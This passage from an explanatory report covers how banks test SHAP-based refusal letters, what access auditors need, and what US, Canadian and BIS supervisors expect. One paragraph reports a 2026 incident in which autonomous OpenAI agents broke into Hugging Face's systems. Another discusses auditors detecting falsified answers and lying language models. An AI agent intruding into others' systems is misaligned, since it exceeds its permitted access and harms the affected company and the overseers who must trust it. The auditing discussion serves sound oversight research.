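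A letter that passes these checks can still mislead its reader. The bank can show sample letters to applicants, ask which of several changes would have led to approval, and run those changes through the model. If loan officers will also see the explanations, the bank needs a randomised trial in which only some of them do. Suppose officers catch half of the model's wrong recommendations without explanations, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. The number of wrong recommendations that each group of officers must judge is about

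$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx 384$$

If a fifth of the recommendations are wrong and each officer reviews 50, the bank needs at least 39 officers in each group. In practice it needs more, because the same officer's judgements tend to be similar. Randomised trials are a well-established way to measure such effects, but a small one can easily miss real harm.

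Evaluators should test explanations with the people or AI agents that will use them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but did not help their investigator agent. The agent sometimes made little use of a tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

### Record the permitted uses and the reasons to stop

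Suppose the letters pass, but the engineers miss every planted penalty for a combination of features. The evaluator then permits SHAP for listing reasons relative to applicants who only just passed. She rules out using it to advise applicants, to declare the model free of shortcuts or to show that the model does not discriminate. She also records the model version, the comparison data and any group with too few cases to judge.

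Before release, she decides what would suspend the letters afterward. A new model version, a new application form, or a comparison group more than six months old suspends them automatically until someone repeats the checks. Other triggers need a threshold. Suppose direct checks contradicted 2% of letters before release, and the bank now checks 300 letters a month and suspends the letters if 12 or more fail. If the error rate stays at 2%, about six will fail in an average month, and 12 or more will fail by chance about once in four years. If the error rate rises to 6%, the first monthly check has about a 95% chance of triggering the suspension.

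This calculation uses a standard quality-control method, but the choice of 12 is a judgement about the harm from false alarms and missed errors. The bank must also compare the model's predictions with actual repayments, because the predictions can get worse even while the letters still describe the model correctly.

### What access evaluators need

The evaluator can check the letters if she can submit applications of her own and see the scores, not just the decisions. To compare groups, she also needs to know each applicant's group. She can plant flaws only if she has the training data and the means to retrain the model. To find out whether the bank chose its explanations selectively, she needs the code, settings and seeds.

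How much deeper access adds depends on the question. When Goyal and colleagues' auditor estimated the difference in a classifier's average predictions for two groups, access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was large enough to use them. Sampling error partly explains why more queries help. If a bank approves about 60% of applicants, a sample of 50 men and 50 women gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points on the gap between their approval rates. With 5,000 of each, the margin is about two points.

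Access mattered far more for catching a developer who reported the model's answer to another input. An auditor who saw only the decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries she made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. In the lie-detection task, an auditor reached 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no such access. With 3,000 conversations and access to the layer, she reached 0.98.

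A company that refuses one kind of access can therefore sometimes compensate by granting another, unless it might be falsifying its answers. The exact trade-offs between kinds of access will not carry over to the bank, because the first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs and, in the third, the value of access varied between language models.

Outsiders who can only collect decisions and explanations are in the weakest position to find these failures. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for complex models with many features, the only way forward is an independent auditor with much greater access to the model, possibly including its training data.

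Even official investigators may not get the access they need. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

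### What supervisors expect

Bank supervisors ask for parts of this procedure as part of model risk management, which covers the harm a bank can suffer from wrong or misused models. In April 2026, American supervisors replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), good development begins with a clear statement of purpose, validation generally comes before a model's first use, and monitoring continues afterwards. The guidance mentions interpretability measures only once, listing them with comparison to other models as ways to assess a model's design when evaluating its theory is less practical. It sets no test of whether those measures are faithful.

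The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that assessed loan applications. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so the toy bank's original rule might not have counted as a model.

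At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. Lenders still have a separate legal duty to give refused applicants true reasons.

Canada's rules for banks and insurers are more specific about explanations. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), developers should set explainability requirements that reflect the model's purpose and possible effect on customers. Independent reviewers should then check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. Institutions should record approved uses and limitations, set monitoring thresholds, and plan for the model's failure. OSFI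 added explainability guidance throughout the model's life cycle after institutions asked for more. The guideline takes effect in May 2027.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed proposals for models that nobody can fully explain. The paper, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, warns that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can be inaccurate, unstable, and plausible but misleading. It proposes stricter explainability standards for riskier uses, and would ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A bank could use a model that fell slightly short of the standard if the model performed clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and the bank had safeguards such as human oversight, automatic circuit breakers and readiness to stop using the model quickly.

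The paper reports no trial of these proposals. The comparison with a simpler model is useful because the bank may find it does not need the complex one. Two other recommendations are weaker. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that one explanation method may not be enough for a complex model, but a bank that runs several can still choose which result to send. They also recommend frequent tests of whether results are stable and repeatable, but a bank could pass these tests with letters that were wrong in the same way every time.
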